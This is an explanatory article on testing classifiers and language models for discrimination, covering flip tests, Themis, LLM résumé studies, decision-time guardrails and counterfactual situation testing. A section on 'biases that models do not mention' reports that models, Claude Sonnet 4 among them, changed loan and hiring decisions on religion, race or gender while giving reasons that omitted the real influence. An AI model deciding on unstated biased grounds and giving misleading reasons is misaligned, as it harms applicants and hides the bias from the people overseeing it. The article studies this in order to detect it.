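The Fair-SMOTE and Fairway papers share seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The Default credit dataset covers 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, and the Heart health dataset covers 297 patients.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Fair-SMOTE (one model) | Fairway (two models) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 11% | 12.6% |
| Adult, race | 3% | 4.7% |
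| COMPAS, sex | 18% | 15.6% |
| COMPAS, race | 8% | 10.0% |
| German credit, sex | 6% | 3.8% |
| Default credit, sex | 6% | 1.7% |
| Heart health, age | 8% | 10.8% |

Fairway flags a larger share of people than Fair-SMOTE in four rows and a smaller share in three, with the largest relative gap on Default credit. On the datasets that only the Fair-SMOTE paper covers, the shares range from 4 percent, for student grades and medical spending, to 19 percent, for a Portuguese bank's marketing records with age as the protected attribute.

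The two columns are measured slightly differently. Chakraborty and colleagues give the median of ten runs for Fair-SMOTE. The Fairway percentages divide the number of deleted records by the size of the whole dataset, although the method deletes records only from the 70 percent used for training. If the counts come from a single training portion, deleted records would make up a larger share of those tested, at about 18 percent for Adult by sex, 22 percent for COMPAS by sex and 5 percent for German credit. That would reverse the order of the two procedures on COMPAS by sex.

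Procedures with similar totals may also flag different people. On Adult by sex, one procedure flags 11 percent of the records and the other 12.6 percent, so the overlap could be anything from none to 11 percent of the records. J and K show one reason the procedures can disagree. A single weight for sex applies the same difference in treatment to everyone, so the flags fall on people near the boundary. If a bank was harsh only towards women with small savings, separate models could pick this up and would flag mostly those women.

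Training separate models for men and women also gives each model fewer people to learn from. Women make up 31 percent of the 1,000 customers in German credit, so a 70 percent training portion contains about 217 women. Even if the lender had treated both sexes identically, two models trained on different people would have somewhat different weights, and some applicants near the boundary would get conflicting predictions. Fair-SMOTE fits one model to the records of both sexes, so its flags depend less on these chance differences, though its weight for sex is still an estimate. A flag from either procedure does not by itself show that the recorded decision was biased.

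### More than one protected attribute

A method that improves fairness by sex alone may reduce fairness by race. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) compared 11 methods for improving fairness and found that they can greatly reduce fairness on protected attributes they do not target. An analyst with two protected attributes therefore has a reason to test them together.

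With a single model, the analyst could flip each attribute separately, flip both at once, or try all the combinations, and the choice affects who gets flagged. Suppose being a woman lowers the log-odds by 0.3 and being non-white lowers them by 0.4. A non-white woman at −0.6 would move to −0.3 as a man and to −0.2 as a white woman, and the model would still refuse her in both cases. As a white man she would reach +0.1 and get the loan, so only the double flip changes her decision. A white woman at −0.2 would also reach +0.1 and get the loan as a white man, but flipping both attributes would make her a non-white man at −0.3, whom the model would refuse. The two effects partly cancel, so an analyst who tried only the double flip would miss her.

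Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Drives Fairness*, create a copy for every combination. If the first protected attribute has n₁ possible values, the second n₂ and so on, each record needs

n₁ × n₂ × … − 1

altered copies. Two attributes with two values each require three copies. Two sexes, five racial groups and three age bands would require 29. To avoid impossible combinations and keep the number manageable, Chen and colleagues use only those that occur in the training data. Their method, FairHOME, does not flag anyone. It combines the model's predictions for the original record and all its copies into one final decision, for instance by majority vote. An analyst who wanted flags instead would have to decide how many copies must receive a different prediction. If one is enough, then each additional copy can only add to the number of flagged people.

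Fairway handles two attributes by splitting the training data into four groups, such as white women, non-white women, white men and non-white men. It trains a model on each group and compares the four predictions. On Adult and COMPAS, this removed no more than 16 percent of the training data. Chakraborty and colleagues did not try three attributes, because the groups would have become too small. Even two attributes can be too many for a small dataset. In German credit, 31 percent of customers are women and 15 percent belong to the smaller of two age groups. If sex and age were unrelated, only about 47 customers would be in both groups, too few to estimate reliable weights for some twenty attributes.

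#### Attributes with more than two values

The North Carolina experiments avoided the problem of multiple values by reducing every protected attribute to two values. Race became white or non-white, and age became young or old, with 25 as an example cutoff. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) also divides people into a privileged and an unprivileged group before flipping, although it updates some related attributes at the same time.

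Merging groups changes what the flip measures. Changing a Black applicant's record to "white" specifies the new group, but changing a white applicant's record to "non-white" does not. Suppose a bank treats Asian applicants like white ones but is much harsher towards Black applicants. The model's single weight for non-white applicants will fall between the weights the two groups would get separately. The flip will then understate the difference for Black applicants and show one for Asian applicants where none exists. When age is reduced to two groups, a 26-year-old and a 70-year-old both become "young", and the model cannot distinguish the size of the two changes.

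Separate categories avoid this but require more copies in the single-model version and more groups in the other. The analyst does not have to know which group is privileged, because the rule only checks whether two predictions match. The Fairway paper lists women as the privileged group in COMPAS and the Fair-SSL paper lists men, but this difference does not affect the rule.

### The choice of classifier

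Chakraborty and colleagues chose logistic regression for Fair-SMOTE because it is simple and needs very little training data compared with deep learning. They say any other supervised model would also work, but concede that "choosing a different model may change the outcome a bit", which they leave to future work. For Fairway, they note that most earlier research on these datasets had used logistic regression and that the approach would work with any classifier. For Fair-SSL, they likewise allow any other simple statistical model.

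The choice of classifier can substantially change who is flagged. The classifier in the earlier loan table ignores sex, so a flip test with it flags nobody, not even C. A decision tree that considers sex only for applicants with small savings could flag only those applicants. With logistic regression, any weight on sex can affect everyone near the decision boundary.

Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues tested the single-model version on ten datasets with five classifiers: logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a support vector classifier. They repeated each experiment 50 times. The number of flagged records depended on the dataset, the classifier and any resampling of the data beforehand. They used the same type of classifier to flag records and to make the final predictions, whereas the original Fair-SMOTE experiments used logistic regression to flag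 records even when the final model was a random forest or a support vector machine.

#### Resampling before the test

Fair-SMOTE resamples the data before running its test. It adds synthetic records until four groups are equally large: men and women with a favourable label, and men and women with an unfavourable one. It creates each synthetic record by picking a real person and mixing in values from that person's nearest neighbours in the same group.

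In Adult, men with low incomes are the largest group, at about 46 percent of the dataset, while women with high incomes make up about 3 percent. Once synthetic records bring all four groups to the same size, they make up about 45 percent of the data and more than 90 percent of the records for women with high incomes. The flip test can then flag a record that does not belong to any real person.

Heidarpour Shahrezaei and colleagues report how much the preparation affects the flags. The figures below are for logistic regression with two protected attributes at once. These are sex and race for Adult and COMPAS, and sex and age for the other datasets.

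| Preparation of the data | Adult | COMPAS | German credit | Heart disease | Student grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 22% | 24% | 12% | 10% |
| Four-way balancing extended to two attributes | 2% | 11% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| Equal rates, with sampling near the boundary | 27% | 47% | 1% | 20% | 27% |

The second row uses Fair-SMOTE's balancing, with eight groups instead of four, and gives percentages of the enlarged dataset. After balancing, women and men have favourable labels equally often, so a model is less likely to give sex a large weight, which probably explains why the shares fall. The method in the third row equalises the rate of favourable labels between groups without enlarging the dataset, and gives priority to records close to the decision boundary when creating new ones. A flip can most easily change the prediction for such records, which would explain the higher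 shares on four of the datasets, though not the fall to 1 percent on German credit.

The Fair-SMOTE paper presents its own shares, such as 11 percent for Adult by sex, before it introduces the balancing step. They therefore appear to describe the original data and are a poor guide to how many records the complete method deletes.

#### Models that memorise the records

A more flexible classifier can remove the distinction between two of the procedures. A decision tree can keep splitting until it reproduces every recorded decision in its training data, except where people with identical attributes received different decisions. If Fairway used such trees, the prediction from a person's own group would, with that exception, always equal the recorded decision. The two predictions would then agree only if the other group's tree also matched the record, which is Fair-SSL's condition. With logistic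 regression, Fairway leaves J's record alone and Fair-SSL discards her label. With fully grown trees, both would treat her the same way, depending only on whether the men's tree also predicted a refusal.

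## Testing the deployed decision system directly

If the decision-maker is software that still accepts applications, an analyst can run the flip test on it and observe both decisions instead of estimating them with a proxy classifier. Suppose a bank's loan software refuses J, the woman with an income of 32 and savings of 20. The analyst changes the sex on her application from female to male and resubmits it, and the software grants the loan.

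The result concerns the software, not the people whose decisions the developer used to train it. J's two results show that the software responds to sex, but not that a loan officer who refused a similar woman years ago did so because of her sex. Conversely, software that ignores sex passes the test even if all the refusals in its training data were discriminatory.

The result also applies only to the version tested. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) examines software that screens job applicants. It points out that preparing dozens of matched résumés for each type of job, and repeating the test whenever the developer retrains the model, is too slow for modern release schedules, and it proposes using language models to write the résumés.

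One advantage of testing software rather than a human employer is that an analyst can submit the same application twice, changing only the protected attribute, and see which individual decisions change. An employer might notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so résumé studies send different ones and measure average gaps between groups.

### Themis and the causal discrimination score

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou presented Themis, an early tool for such tests, in *Fairness Testing* (2017). Themis estimates a causal discrimination score, which is the share of all possible inputs for which changing only the protected attribute changes the software's output. When Themis tests several attributes together, an input counts if at least one new combination of their values changes the output.

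Real software has too many possible inputs to try them all, so Themis samples them. The user supplies a schema that lists the valid values of each attribute.

1. It draws a value for every attribute at random, with each value equally likely, and runs the software on the result.
2. It runs the software on copies that differ only in the protected attribute, until one copy gets a different output or none remain.
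3. It repeats this with new inputs and keeps track of p, the share whose output changed.
4. After a minimum number of inputs r, it stops once the margin of error, z · √(p(1 − p)/r), is below the limit that the user chose.

Themis needs about 260 inputs to estimate a true discrimination score of 11 percent with a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 99 percent confidence (z = 2.58). The stopping rule is weak when discrimination is rare. If no output changes among the first inputs, the estimated score p and the calculated margin of error are both 0, so Themis stops at the minimum number of inputs.

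Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 classifiers trained on the Adult or German credit dataset, 12 of them built with methods meant to prevent discrimination. One was a decision tree whose training algorithm considered gender when choosing the splits, to avoid group discrimination. On Adult, the tree's rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, but changing the gender altered its prediction for 11.27 percent of inputs.

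Both figures can be right because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the group rates. Let a be the share of inputs that get the favourable prediction only when sex is set to male, and b the share that get it only when sex is set to female. The gap between the groups is |a − b|, but the causal score is a + b. The tree's two scores imply that a and b are about 5.9 and 5.4 percent, in either order. A training method that only equalises the group rates can leave all of these changes in place.

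The same tree did much worse on race, which its training had not targeted. Changing race altered the prediction for 38.40 percent of inputs. The group gap was 36.55 points, so nearly all of these changes were in the same direction. Across the 20 classifiers, those without protection against discrimination mostly scored lower than those with it, except among the logistic regressions.

These percentages do not describe real people, because a uniform draw gives rare values the same chance as common ones. A country of birth shared by a few dozen people in Adult comes up as often as the United States. The draw can also produce combinations that nobody has, such as a married teenager with a doctorate, or a woman whose relationship is listed as "husband". Galhotra and colleagues call the score "apparent discrimination" when it is calculated on a narrower set of inputs, such as a bank's actual customers.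 A bank needs that version to find out how many of its applicants the software treats differently.

Scores for several attributes together need even more caution. One classifier with no protection against discrimination scored 98.1 percent for race and country of birth combined. Adult has five racial groups and about 40 countries of birth, so each input has roughly 200 altered copies, and the input counts towards the score if any one of them gets a different prediction. Adding attributes creates more copies, which can raise the score but never lower it. Once a set of attributes exceeds the user's threshold, every larger set containing it must too, so Themis skips those larger sets. This reduced the number of tests for causal discrimination by a factor of 148 on average, or 26 by the geometric mean, which is less affected by a few extreme cases.

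### Searching for discriminatory inputs

Random sampling can estimate how common discrimination is, but it finds examples slowly. Aequitas, the tool in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (2018), starts with random inputs and then searches near any whose output changed when the protected attribute was flipped, because similar inputs are often discriminatory too. It uses the examples it finds to retrain the model. *Fairness Invariants* lists many successors. ExpGA uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects promising inputs, and LIMI tries to generate realistic ones. Others, such as ADF and NeuronFair, need access to the model's internal workings. A directed search finds far more cases in the same time. In one-hour runs on 12 neural networks trained on the Adult dataset, a version of Themis, which samples randomly, found 7,000 to 8,000 discriminatory inputs per network,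 while LIMI found 24,000 to 74,000. LIMI's higher counts do not mean that the networks discriminate more often, because LIMI deliberately searches for discriminatory inputs.

### Changing names in applications read by language models

Large language models can take a whole résumé as input, so researchers can repeat the classic résumé studies with a model in place of the employer. They change the applicant's name, or add a statement about the applicant, and compare the model's answers. Most of these studies test a general-purpose model with instructions written by the researchers, which may differ from those in an employer's screening system.

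Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The names came from the résumé experiments with human employers. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies, and had to say yes or no to a phone interview without writing out any reasoning.

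GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, returned a yes for white-named applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black-named ones, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues found among large employers. Of the 13 newer models, four showed no significant gap and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those nine results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 other models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models after the initial training on text. But they tested only one model from 2023, so the evidence for a change between generations is weak.

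As with Themis, the average gap understates how many decisions changed. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two profiles different answers in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8 percent. The white-named applicant succeeded in 953 of these pairs and the Black-named applicant in 443, and the difference of 510 produces the 2.12-point gap. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 15 percent of pairs, but its gap was only 3 points. Some of these changes may not be due to race, since two white names might also get different answers.

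#### Adding realistic details

A year earlier, Karvonen and Marks had found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) that the size of the gap can depend on the rest of the prompt. They tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-24B on résumés of information technology workers, always with an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the models showed little bias. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, and whenever there was a gap, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

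Removing the names would not necessarily solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks also found that the models' decisions changed when anonymous résumés mentioned membership of an alumni network at a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) rather than a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on 60 Japanese-format résumés with 12 pairs of names and found a bias towards women. Instructing the models to be neutral made no meaningful difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. The two findings are compatible, because removing the name only works if nothing else in the résumé reveals the same information.

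#### Biases that models do not mention

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may leave out some influences on the decision, so an employer who reads it could miss discrimination. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such omitted influences in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

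Their method does not start from a fixed list of protected attributes. A language model reads 30 of the applications and suggests characteristics that might affect the decision. For each characteristic, a model writes two versions of an application, one that makes it more prominent and one that removes or reverses it. The method reports a bias if two conditions hold:

- The decisions shift significantly in one direction, after a correction for the number of characteristics tested.
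- The model cites the characteristic as a reason in no more than 30 percent of the discordant pairs.

In hiring, the method found unmentioned gender bias in five of the seven models and unmentioned racial bias in five. The gaps were about 3 to 5 percentage points and favoured women and applicants with Black-sounding names. In the loan and university tests, the gaps ranged from 1.5 to 6 points, and the gender and race effects again favoured women and minority applicants. The method also found effects that a test limited to protected attributes would miss. For example, two models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone.

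Claude Sonnet 4 approved one of two loan applications and refused the other, though they differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the applicant's debts as too high for their income in the refusal, but as outweighed by good credit in the approval. Across all 2,500 applications, it approved those from members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed.

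To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply particular biases without mentioning them. The method detected 85 percent of these biases. Its weak point is that rewriting can change more than the intended characteristic. An automatic check discarded 42 percent of the suggested characteristics for this reason, and some flawed rewrites probably passed. The hiring test used only one job, software engineer, so the bias towards women that it found might not appear in other occupations.

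### Why the studies disagree

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less. They sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

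A model may treat groups differently depending on whether it rates applicants one at a time or ranks them side by side. A study of charity applications reported that models favoured minority applicants in ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran later found that models also favoured minority applicants in their rating tests, but by about half as much. For rankings, they could rule out a penalty as large as the earlier study's in hiring, but not in lending or triage. Being listed first in a ranking helped an applicant as much as any demographic difference they measured, so if a test always lists one group first, the effect of position could look like discrimination.

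Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, controlled for order effects by presenting each pair of candidates in both orders. Ten openly available models chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, with 121,600 requests to each version of a model. The researchers varied the race and gender implied by the name, and the graduation date, which indicates age. They compared each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. Post-training lowered the callback rate of older applicants relative to younger ones by 3.6 percentage points on average. A study that changed only names would not detect this shift, which appeared in eight of the ten models.

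The size of the gap a test can detect also depends on its sample size. With 24,024 pairs per model, Gao and colleagues could detect gaps of less than half a point. Vohra and Ravikiran divided a similar number of requests among five models, three kinds of decision and two forms of question, so their lack of significant results does not rule out small gaps.

Karvonen and Marks probably found larger gaps than Gao and colleagues because they added company details and told the models to be selective. Having the models write out their reasoning before answering may also reduce the gaps. Arcuschin and colleagues used Karvonen and Marks's résumés and found gaps about half as large, which they partly attribute to this reasoning.

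Vohra and Ravikiran report that models nearly always detect an undisguised test. If this affects their answers, the results may not carry over to real applications. Résumé studies with human employers largely avoid this problem. An employer that uses a model can reduce it by testing its own system with the same instructions and company information it uses for real applicants, and by mixing the test pairs in with ordinary applications. Changing a name may still change what the application suggests about the applicant's class or age.

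### Guardrails at decision time

Once a flip test has found discriminatory decisions, the operator can retrain the model or stop it from deciding similar cases. The tool presented in *Fairness Invariants*, called Remi, takes the second approach:

1. It flips the protected attribute of each input and labels the resulting pair by whether the system's decision changed.
2. It trains a decision tree on these labels, much as Luong and colleagues did with their flags, and turns the paths that lead to changed decisions into rules.
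3. When a new applicant matches a rule, the system withholds its decision and refers the case to a person.

In one test, a simple program predicted reoffending for 6,908 people from COMPAS. Changing the person's sex changed the prediction for 206 of them. Remi found a single rule that covered all 206 and nobody else: aged 20 or under, with at most three prior offences. Referring these people to a human removed every discriminatory prediction. A hiring program was harder, because although Remi reduced discriminatory decisions from 2,250 to two, its rules also blocked 2,670 applicants whose result would not have changed if the protected attribute were flipped.

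The main test covered 20 neural networks, 12 trained on Adult and eight on the Portuguese bank's marketing data. The guardrails cut the number of discriminatory decisions by 40 to 70 percent, a range that matches the results for inputs found with Themis. Retraining on the same inputs reduced the number much less, and often increased it. The percentage depends strongly on the search tool, as the figures for one of the Adult networks show.

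| Search tool | Discriminatory decisions found | After retraining | With guardrails | Cut by guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | 7,173 | 7,571 | 4,111 | 43% |
| ExpGA | 26,647 | 15,687 | 4,234 | 84% |
| LIMI | 38,049 | 13,338 | 4,294 | 88% |

About 4,000 discriminatory decisions remained in each case, so the higher percentages come mostly from the larger number at the start. Guardrails still did better than retraining with all three tools, both here and on the other Adult networks. Retraining did poorly partly because it sometimes ruined the model. Several retrained networks had an F1 score of 0.00, meaning they correctly identified almost none of the people with high incomes.

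On this network, with Themis as the search tool, the guardrails prevented 3,062 discriminatory decisions but also blocked 1,323 harmless ones. Remi needed more than 400 rules for each Adult network, with an average of 14 to 19 conditions per rule, so these rules are much harder to understand than the one for young defendants. A referral counts as a success whatever the human reviewer decides. The reviewer may also discriminate, and the operator cannot check this by resubmitting the case with the sex changed.

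Rules of this kind need attributes with definite values, such as age or prior offences, which a free-text résumé does not supply in a fixed form. Karvonen and Marks instead changed language models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside a model. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages as a "direction" for race. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, and did the same for gender. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1 point. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5 percent for Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B and by 1 to 3.7 percent for the Gemma-3 models. An employer who uses GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface cannot apply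 the method, because it requires access to the activations.

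## What else should change when the attribute is flipped

A flip test changes one column of a record and leaves the others alone, which can produce unrealistic records. The Adult dataset has one column for sex and another for a person's role in the family, with values such as "husband" and "wife". Flipping the sex of a married woman produces a man whose role is "wife". The classifier's training data contains almost no such records, so its prediction for this one is unreliable. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) warn in *FlipTest* that unrealistic records can undermine a test's conclusions.

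The flip can also miss unequal treatment. Because "woman" and "wife" nearly always occur together among married people, a classifier can attach the effect of being a married woman to either column. Suppose it gives sex no weight but scores "wife" lower than "husband". Changing only the sex column then changes no predictions, so the classifier passes the test.

An analyst can fix this by changing "wife" to "husband" along with the sex. Few people would object, because the two words describe the same position in a marriage. Work history is harder to adjust. Suppose a woman has eight years of experience and would have had eleven if she had not left work to raise children. Flipping only her sex produces a plausible record, but it is unclear whether her male counterpart should have eight years or eleven.

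### Two readings of "the same person"

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, describe a university that grants tenure based only on the number of publications. It turns down both Clara and Mike, who have 12 each, so comparing them gives no sign of discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and research on academic careers has found that parenthood holds women back more than men. If she would have published 18 papers without that burden, a better match might be Vincent, who has 18 and got tenure.

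In discrimination law, the person whose treatment is set against the complainant's is the comparator, who may be real or hypothetical. Mike is a *ceteris paribus* ("all else equal") comparator. He belongs to the other group, and his remaining attributes x′ lie within a small distance ε of Clara's attributes x:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Vincent is a *mutatis mutandis* ("with the necessary changes made") comparator. To find him, the analyst first uses a model g to estimate what Clara's attributes would have been if she were a man, and then looks for someone close to that estimate:

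d(g(x), x′) ≤ ε

The altered record g(x) is a causal counterfactual, in which the protected attribute changes together with the attributes it influenced. If sex had no influence on publications, g would change no other attribute and the two comparators would be the same. Flip tests, résumé studies and the neighbour comparison all hold the other attributes fixed.

Both choices involve a judgement about fairness. Choosing Mike means accepting 12 papers as a fair measure of Clara's work, while choosing Vincent means treating the six missing papers as an effect of her sex that the university should not hold against her.

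### The objection to holding everything else fixed

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that the fixed-attribute comparison rests on a mistake about what race is. Her main examples come from policing and prosecution.

1. Courts and social scientists usually define racial discrimination as an effect of race: a person suffers an outcome that an otherwise identical person of another race would have avoided.
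2. That definition makes sense only if someone's race could change while everything else relevant to judging the decision stayed the same.
3. Race is not a biological trait. Slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregated housing and schools created the racial categories, and skin colour and names are merely the signs by which people recognise them.
4. Because race consists of these social relations, it shapes what a person's other characteristics mean. An arrest record, for instance, may reveal less about someone's conduct if the police stop people like them more often.
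5. An analyst can therefore isolate "race alone" only by reducing race to its signs, which contradicts the third premise.

She concludes that discrimination cannot mean the effect of race with everything else held fixed. She disputes the claim that experiments can isolate race, which is a different objection from saying that researchers cannot change anyone's race. Researchers can get round that problem by changing the name on a résumé, and the comedian Eddie Murphy got round it in a 1984 television sketch by wearing white make-up to see how New Yorkers treated a white man.

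Kohler-Hausmann instead calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for a concept that both describes and judges, as "chivalry" does. An act is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. In one of her examples, an employer dismisses a pregnant worker and says the reason was her need for physical accommodations, not her pregnancy. The employer could pass a fixed-attribute comparison, because they might also have dismissed a non-pregnant worker with the same needs. But those needs are part of what pregnancy is. Recognising the discrimination takes knowledge of pregnancy and a view about what employers owe pregnant workers.

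She does not dismiss audit studies. She thinks they persuade because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment. Choosing which attributes to hold fixed is likewise a moral decision about what a decision-maker may fairly consider. The same applies to the neighbour comparison, where somebody has to decide whether the distance should include postcode.

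### Replies to the objection

The legal reply is that a claim of direct discrimination requires holding qualifications fixed. According to an article in Phenomenal World (2019), the computer scientist Judea Pearl takes his account of discrimination from a court decision, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*. The court's test was whether a worker of another race, alike in every other respect, would have received the same treatment. By that standard, Mike is the right comparator for Clara, because the university applied the same rule to both.

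Clara could still bring a claim of indirect discrimination, arguing that the rule puts mothers at a disadvantage. In European Union law, a decision-maker can justify indirect discrimination by showing a legitimate aim and proportionate means, but cannot in principle justify direct discrimination. A fixed-attribute comparison and a causal counterfactual can therefore both be sound evidence, but for different claims.

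Alvarez and Ruggieri accept this division. They think keeping the other attributes fixed suits cases such as orchestra auditions behind a screen, where the panel wants to judge only how well someone plays and has little reason to link that to sex. Résumés are less straightforward because, even without a name, they list a school and extracurricular activities, which an employer may defend as signs of potential although they are also linked to race.

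Another reply is that the experiment measures the effect of *perceived* race. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), this is the predominant view of what the effect of race means among researchers on causal inference. Changing the name on an invented résumé changes the race the employer perceives, so researchers don't have to imagine how a real applicant's life would have gone. This works less well for past loan applications, because the incomes and savings belong to real people and may already reflect their race or sex.

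Alvarez and Ruggieri agree with Kohler-Hausmann that the comparator should reflect such influences, but they disagree that analysts should give up causal models. They object that she offers no replacement for these models. She does offer a definition, but it depends on an account of the social categories and a theory of justice, both of which she deliberately leaves open. An analyst would have to supply both before applying the definition to a file of loan decisions.

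### Counterfactual situation testing

In 2023 Alvarez and Ruggieri put the causal alternative into practice with a method they call counterfactual situation testing, which they extended in a 2025 journal article. The method compares how a woman was treated with how two groups were treated: women similar to her, and men similar to the man she would have been.

To describe that man, the analyst needs a causal graph and equations that state how strongly each attribute influences the next. Suppose sex influences both income and savings, and income also influences savings. With amounts in thousands, and "woman" equal to 1 for women and 0 for men, the equations might be

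income = 42 − 8 × woman + U₁

savings = 0.25 × income − 2 × woman + U₂

U₁ and U₂ stand for everything else that affects a person's income and savings, such as occupation or luck. J, the woman from the earlier examples, has an income of 32 and savings of 20. Computing her causal counterfactual takes three steps.

1. **Abduction.** The analyst works out J's own values of U₁ and U₂ from her record. U₁ = 32 − 42 + 8 = −2, and U₂ = 20 − 8 + 2 = 14.
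2. **Action.** The analyst sets "woman" to 0.
3. **Prediction.** The analyst recalculates both attributes, keeping J's values of U₁ and U₂. Her income becomes 42 − 2 = 40, and her savings become 0.25 × 40 + 14 = 24.

Her savings rise by 4, half because the direct penalty for women disappears and half because her income is higher.

The classifier in the first table of loan applicants grants a loan to anyone with an income of at least 39. It ignores sex, so J is still refused when a flip test changes only her sex, but her causal counterfactual has an income of 40 and gets the loan.

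The method then returns to real records:

1. It finds the k women nearest to J's actual record, with an income of 32 and savings of 20. They form the control group.
2. It finds the k men nearest to her causal counterfactual, with an income of 40 and savings of 24. They form the test group.
3. It subtracts the refusal rate in the test group from the rate in the control group.
4. It flags J if the difference exceeds a tolerance τ, which Alvarez and Ruggieri set to zero in their main experiments. The flag is statistically significant if the lower end of a one-sided 95 percent confidence interval is also above τ.

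In the original neighbour comparison, the men, like the women, would have been those nearest to 32 and 20. Alvarez and Ruggieri defend the change by arguing that if a woman has to work harder than a man to reach the same salary, comparing her with men on that salary ignores the extra work.

The analyst could skip the groups and compare the decision for J with the decision for her causal counterfactual. This comparison tests for counterfactual fairness, a standard Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Alvarez and Ruggieri prefer groups because a single pair might be an exception, and because courts often expect some statistical certainty.

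### Results on simulated and real applicants

The first experiment used 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. The simulation lowered women's salaries by $15,000 on average. It also lowered their account balances by an average of $1,200 directly, plus 30 cents for every dollar of lost salary. The bank lent to anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeded $225,000, whatever their sex. The journal article gives acceptance figures of 13.5 percent for women and 40 percent for men. These add up to the overall rate of 53.5 percent, so they appear to be shares of all applicants. If so, the bank accepted about 39 percent of the women and 61 percent of the men.

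The second experiment used the undergraduate grades and admission test scores of 21,790 real applicants to American law schools. Alvarez and Ruggieri made up the admission decisions with a rule based on the typical entry requirements at Yale. The rule admitted only 505 people, or 2.3 percent. Because the decisions were made up, the results don't measure discrimination by any actual law school.

The table gives the number of people each method flagged, with statistically significant cases in brackets. The last row compares non-white women as one group with everybody else.

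| Data and protected attribute | Neighbour comparison, k = 15 | Causal version, k = 15 | Neighbour comparison, k = 250 | Causal version, k = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated loans, sex | 55 (44) | 288 (272) | 204 (148) | 534 (519) |
| Law school, race | 33 (28) | 256 (244) | 78 (61) | 503 (494) |
| Law school, sex | 77 (57) | 78 (43) | 484 (366) | 493 (341) |
| Law school, race and sex jointly | 14 (14) | 130 (130) | 29 (26) | 199 (199) |

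With k at 15, the causal version flagged all 55 women in the loan data whom the neighbour comparison had flagged, plus 233 more. For these additional women, the bank had refused 92 percent of the control group on average. It had refused 99 percent of the men with similar finances, so the neighbour comparison showed no disadvantage. But it had refused only 5 percent of the men near the women's causal counterfactuals.

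The two methods measure different things, so the higher count does not make the causal version more accurate. The simulated bank used only salary and balance, so a man and a woman with identical finances always got the same decision. The neighbour comparison's 55 flags must come from imperfect matches, where the nearest men fell on the other side of the bank's threshold. It also found 45 women who seemed to be favoured over similar men, about as many as one would expect if the matches erred in both directions. The causal version found no favoured women, and its 288 flags reflect the lower salaries and balances that the simulation assigned to women.

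In the law-school data, the causal version flagged far more people by race than the neighbour comparison did, but almost the same number by sex. For sex, it found fewer significant cases at k = 15 and k = 250 and more at the sizes in between. The difference for sex is probably small because, in the fitted equations, sex has a much smaller effect on grades and test scores than race does, so a woman's causal counterfactual is close to her actual record.

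The significant cases at k = 15 need some caution. If the bank refused all 15 women in the control group and accepted all 15 men in the test group, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, even though groups of 15 are too small for complete certainty. Very large groups have a different drawback, because once k covers everyone in the data, every woman's score is the overall gap between the sexes.

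#### Flagged women who got the loan

Alvarez and Ruggieri also ran a version that counts the complainant and her causal counterfactual as members of their groups. At k = 15, it flagged 420 women in the loan data. Counterfactual fairness flagged 376, all among the 420. Alvarez and Ruggieri present the other 44 as evidence that a model can be counterfactually fair and still discriminate.

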